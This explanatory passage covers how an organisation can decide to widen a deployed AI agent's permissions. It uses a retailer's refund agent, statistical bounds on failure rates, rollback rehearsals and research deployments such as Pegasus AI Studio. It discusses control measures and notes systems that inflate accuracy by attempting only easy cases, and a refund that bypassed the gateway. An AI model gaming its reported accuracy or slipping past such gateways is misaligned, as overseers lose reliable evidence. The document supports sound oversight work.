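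The paper describes two deployed systems, each working one level below its capability. One finds and repairs missing data from drilling sensors. It could do the whole job alone, but a person supervises it and approves consequential actions because a bad repair can corrupt other data that depends on it. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is limited to advising because staff can't undo the installation of wrongly sized equipment down a well. The paper gives reasons for these limits but no failure rates, so readers can't tell from it how much harm the limits prevented.

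Keeping the two ratings separate helps when either one changes. A better model may choose the correct refund more often, but a wrong refund still costs the same and is just as hard to recover. The retailer can also withdraw permission after an incident without having to show that the agent has become less capable. Even a simple agent may need no approval for a harmless task, such as adding a courier's tracking number to an internal note.

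Permission also depends on things that capability tests don't cover. Cuneo and colleagues require technical support for the deployment, permission under law, contract and company policy, and an accountable person who accepts the remaining risk. Meeting one requirement does not satisfy the others.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent fails on a share *p* of its actions, and each action is independent of the others. The chance that *n* actions in a row all succeed is:

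(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound *U* is the failure rate at which a clean record of that length would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives:

*U* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an agent completes *n* actions without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n* for large *n*. After 300 actions without a failure, the bound is about 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but a 1% rate is still consistent with the results and would mean 20 failures a day at 2,000 actions a day. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 actions in total without a failure.

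The retailer should calculate the bound separately for each combination of identity, action and destination. Imagine a smaller shop whose agent completes 300 actions without a failure:

| Action | Clean results | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | 250 | 1.2% |
| Reply to a customer | 44 | 6.6% |
| Refund | 6 | 39% |
| All actions together | 300 | 1.0% |

Six refunds without an error can't rule out a failure rate above one in three. The 250 lookups provide almost no information about refunds, because they use a different tool and require no decision about money. A manager who saw only the last row might therefore conclude too early that the agent was ready to pay more refunds.

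If some actions failed, the bound is higher. For *k* failures among *n* actions, the spreadsheet formula is BETA.INV(0.95, *k* + 1, *n* − *k*). In the week of 9 November, three of the retailer's 120 approved refunds were missing, duplicated or altered, which gives a bound of 6.3%.

The retailer should set the number of actions before it starts counting. Otherwise it could restart after every failure until it got 300 clean refunds in a row by luck. A restart is reasonable after someone has found and fixed the cause of a failure, because the earlier results came from a system that has since changed.

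### Why a pilot can look safer than wider use

The formula applies only if the pilot's cases resemble the later ones. Pilots often start with volunteers who know the product well, choose suitable cases and rephrase a request when the first answer looks wrong. New users may do none of this.

Suppose the agent fails on 0.1% of easy cases and 10% of hard ones. If hard cases make up 5% of the pilot, the overall failure rate is:

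0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%

If they make up 30% of the work after expansion, the rate becomes:

0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 10% ≈ 3.1%

The failure rate is now five times as high, although the agent hasn't changed. Zhao and colleagues warn that a system can appear more accurate by attempting only easy incidents or handing difficult ones back to people. They recommend reporting the numbers of both eligible and attempted cases. The retailer could assign eligible refunds to the agent at random and include representatives who did not volunteer.

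Results may also depend on each other. Suppose 300 refunds come from 30 faulty product batches, ten from each. If the agent applies one rule to a whole batch, all ten refunds succeed or fail together. The retailer then has only 30 independent results, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues similarly calculate the uncertainty for their 60,000 test cases across 30 separate runs, because the cases are not independent samples from a real workplace.

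Cuneo and colleagues point out that an absence of incidents is meaningful only if detection and evidence collection could have revealed them. If the retailer's checks catch half of all wrong refunds at random, the true failure rate could still be about 2% after 300 refunds with no detected errors.

### A rule for expansion

The retailer can require an expansion to meet five conditions:

1. **Failures:** the upper bound for the exact combination and range is below a limit that the retailer set before collecting results.
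2. **Unexplained results:** the latest three-way matches contain none.
3. **Visibility gaps:** no open gap affects the combination.
4. **Reviewers:** they have time to read the additional previews and still catch planted errors.
5. **Rollback:** staff have restored the earlier scope in a rehearsal and confirmed that the gateway enforces it.

For refunds, the first condition can depend on money. Let *v* be the number of refunds a week in the new range, *m* the largest amount that one failure could lose, and *L* the average weekly loss that the payments manager accepts. The condition is:

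*U* × *v* × *m* ≤ *L*

A bad week could still cost more than this average, so the gateway also needs its daily limit. For actions whose harm has no clear price, such as sending a customer's address to the wrong person, the retailer can instead set a maximum number of failures per year.

Unexplained results need their own condition for expansion because a failure rate can miss them. The November refund that bypassed the gateway was not one of the 120 approved refunds, so their failure rate would not include it, and it would have been serious even after 10,000 approved refunds without a problem.

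Meeting the five conditions allows an expansion but does not require one. The scope's approver still has to decide whether it is useful.

### Raising the refund limit from $50 to $200

Suppose the retailer fixes the faults it found in November and renews the scope on 30 November with the same $50 limit. Over the next three weeks, the agent pays 360 refunds after approval, and all of them match. The bound on their failure rate is 0.83%, but every refund was for $50 or less, so they provide little evidence about a $180 refund, which may involve a different product, return policy or type of complaint.

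The retailer collects that evidence without risking the money by having the agent prepare refunds above $50 and the payments team check and pay them. Any correction counts as a failure, which may overstate the eventual losses because a supervisor will still approve each refund after the expansion. But reviewers miss too many errors for the retailer to rely on them here.

The retailer expects 14 refunds a week between $50 and $100 and six between $100 and $200. Before starting, it decides to judge the two ranges separately and to accept an average loss of up to $100 a week from each. Three weeks later, the results are:

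| Condition | Above $50, up to $100 | Above $100, up to $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | None in 42 cases; bound 6.9%, or about $96 a week | One in 18 cases; bound 23.8%, or about $285 a week |
| Unexplained results | None | None |
| Visibility gaps | None open | The preview omits whether the warehouse has received the returned goods |
| Reviewers | 21 more minutes a week, which the payments team can cover | 9 more minutes a week, which the payments team can cover |
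| Rollback | Rehearsed | Rehearsed |
| Decision | Expand | Wait |

The single failure was a $160 refund that the agent prepared before the customer had returned the goods. Company policy requires the warehouse to confirm the return before any refund above $100, so the smaller refunds could not have revealed this fault.

Eighteen of the larger refunds would have been too few even with no failures, because the bound would still be 15.3%, or about $184 a week. After the retailer adds the warehouse's confirmation to the preview, it needs 35 of these refunds without a failure, which will take about six weeks.

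The retailer can therefore raise the limit to $100 and leave larger refunds to the payments team. Choosing the ranges in advance was important because if the retailer had looked for the largest limit that excluded the failure, the bound would have made the agent look safer than it was.

### Changing one thing at a time

The retailer should leave the supervisor's approval and the $1,000 daily limit unchanged when it raises the refund limit. If it also added 50 representatives and removed approval, it could not tell which change caused a rise in wrong refunds. Before removing approval, the retailer must also count how often supervisors rejected or corrected the agent's requests, because the 360 matched refunds show how well the agent and supervisors worked together, not how well the agent would work alone.

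Changing one thing at a time is slow, since six changes observed for three weeks each would take more than four months. The retailer can save time by making unrelated changes together, such as raising the refund limit and adding a second channel for the weekly summary, because it counts their results separately. Changes made together should not depend on the same new model or connector.

Some updates weaken the old evidence even when the approved scope stays the same. Cuneo and colleagues would reassess a deployment after changes to its behaviour, data, models, tools, costs, scale or legal duties, among other things. For the retailer, the most common cases would be:

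| Change | What may be different | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The agent may choose another tool or amount | Replay past cases, then have people approve every write action while comparing the models on live work |
| New prompt | The agent may attempt cases it used to hand over | Replay past cases and read every one with a different outcome |
| Connector update | The same call may have new side effects | Suspend its write actions until they pass tests in a copy of the receiving system |
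| New gateway rules | The gateway may let other requests through | Replay past requests and list those newly allowed, sent to review or refused |
| Reduced logging | Staff may no longer notice failures | Return to shadow mode until the records are reliable |

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest the comparison for gateway rules because a one-line edit can change decisions in ways that are hard to see from the text. Zhao and colleagues recommend returning to shadow mode, where an agent that pays refunds would only propose them.

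A replay is a quick way to find differences between the old and new models, but if the new model asks a customer a question that the old one didn't, the saved conversation contains no answer. A few weeks of supervised work can cover such cases.

### Rollback and contraction

Restoring the previous scope may not stop every action that the newer one allowed. Suppose a supervisor approves an $80 refund at 10:00 and the retailer lowers the limit back to $50 at 10:02. If the gateway checked the limit only when it requested approval, the payment could still go through at 10:03.

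The rehearsal should include this case. In a test copy of the payment system, staff leave an approved $80 refund waiting, restore the $50 limit, and check that the gateway refuses both the waiting refund and a new one. They should also measure how long the change takes and confirm that employees can take over the work. A representative who hasn't issued a refund for six months may no longer have the necessary access or remember the procedure.

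Rollback doesn't recover money the agent has already sent, so staff also need a list of the refunds made under the wider scope and a way to contact the customers who received them.

Reducing the scope should require less evidence than expanding it. Cuneo and colleagues let an organisation narrow or suspend an agent's activity as a protective response, but require a new decision for any expansion. The payments manager should be able to suspend refunds after one unexplained payment, without first proving that the failure rate has risen.

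But permanently reducing the agent's scope after every mistake would be too strict. If the true failure rate is 1%, an agent that makes 14 larger refunds a week has about a 76% chance of at least one failure within ten weeks. After an ordinary mistake, the team could instead pause the new range until someone finds the cause. Zhao and colleagues also recommend monitoring how often people override the agent or reverse its actions, because both can become more frequent before a serious loss.

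### PegasusAI Studio

Impressive results can still be weak evidence for removing approval, as one research deployment shows. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web service in which AI agents help scientists write, run and repair large computing jobs on shared machines. The service has three levels: "assist", where the agent proposes changes; "approve", where it acts but asks before higher-risk steps; and "autopilot", where it acts without asking.

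The service uses "approve" by default. The agent can read logs and edit files in the user's own project without asking. It must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, partly because it might otherwise change the settings that control its own permissions. It must also ask before submitting any job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

In one case, the agent helped reconstruct the Event Horizon Telescope's images of a black hole. After two failed runs, it identified missing software packages, rebuilt them with the user's approval and resubmitted the work. All 55 jobs then succeeded, less than an hour after the first failure. In a second case, on gravitational waves, all 350 jobs in the final run succeeded.

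Those totals are weak evidence for letting the agent resubmit work by itself. The 350 jobs came from one submission, so they provide only one result on whether the agent should have submitted it. Even if the final runs of the four main case studies were four independent successes, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 53%. Thareja and colleagues also chose the cases themselves, and most users were the system's developers or collaborators who already knew the software.

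They lack evidence that the agent can perform any class of action reliably without human correction, so they have not moved any to autopilot. To collect that evidence, the service records whether a user asked the agent about a failed run, whether the user tried again and how the new run ended. It then asks whether the agent's suggestion helped. At the time of the paper, they had no feedback to evaluate.

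GovTech extended its coding agents to more agencies, but its published account gave no error rates. Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code. In its tester study, the automatic check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did, which supports the change for similar coding work but doesn't show that a retailer could safely stop requiring approval for refunds.

### The cost of waiting

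Waiting also takes staff time, which the retailer can compare with the possible loss. Suppose the payments team takes six minutes to check and pay a larger refund, but only 90 seconds to review one that the agent will pay. For six refunds a week between $100 and $200, the expansion would save 27 minutes a week. Waiting is the better choice here because six more weeks of testing would take less than three extra hours of the team's time, while the current evidence can't rule out an average loss of $285 a week.

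The answer could change if customers were waiting ten days for refunds they needed, or if employees made more mistakes than the agent. The retailer should measure the employees' error rate on the same kinds of cases, because employees will keep making those errors while the expansion is delayed. The World Economic Forum recommends recording the expected benefit before deployment so that managers can weigh it against the work of oversight.

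Rules that are too cautious can also waste reviewers' time. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested their decision software on 150 constructed cases based on EU and Austrian rules. It allowed nothing that the two human annotators would have stopped, but it sent 30 cases to review that both would have allowed. If the retailer's gateway also sent harmless requests to review, the retailer could write a narrower rule for them and test it as an expansion, while leaving the other approvals in place.
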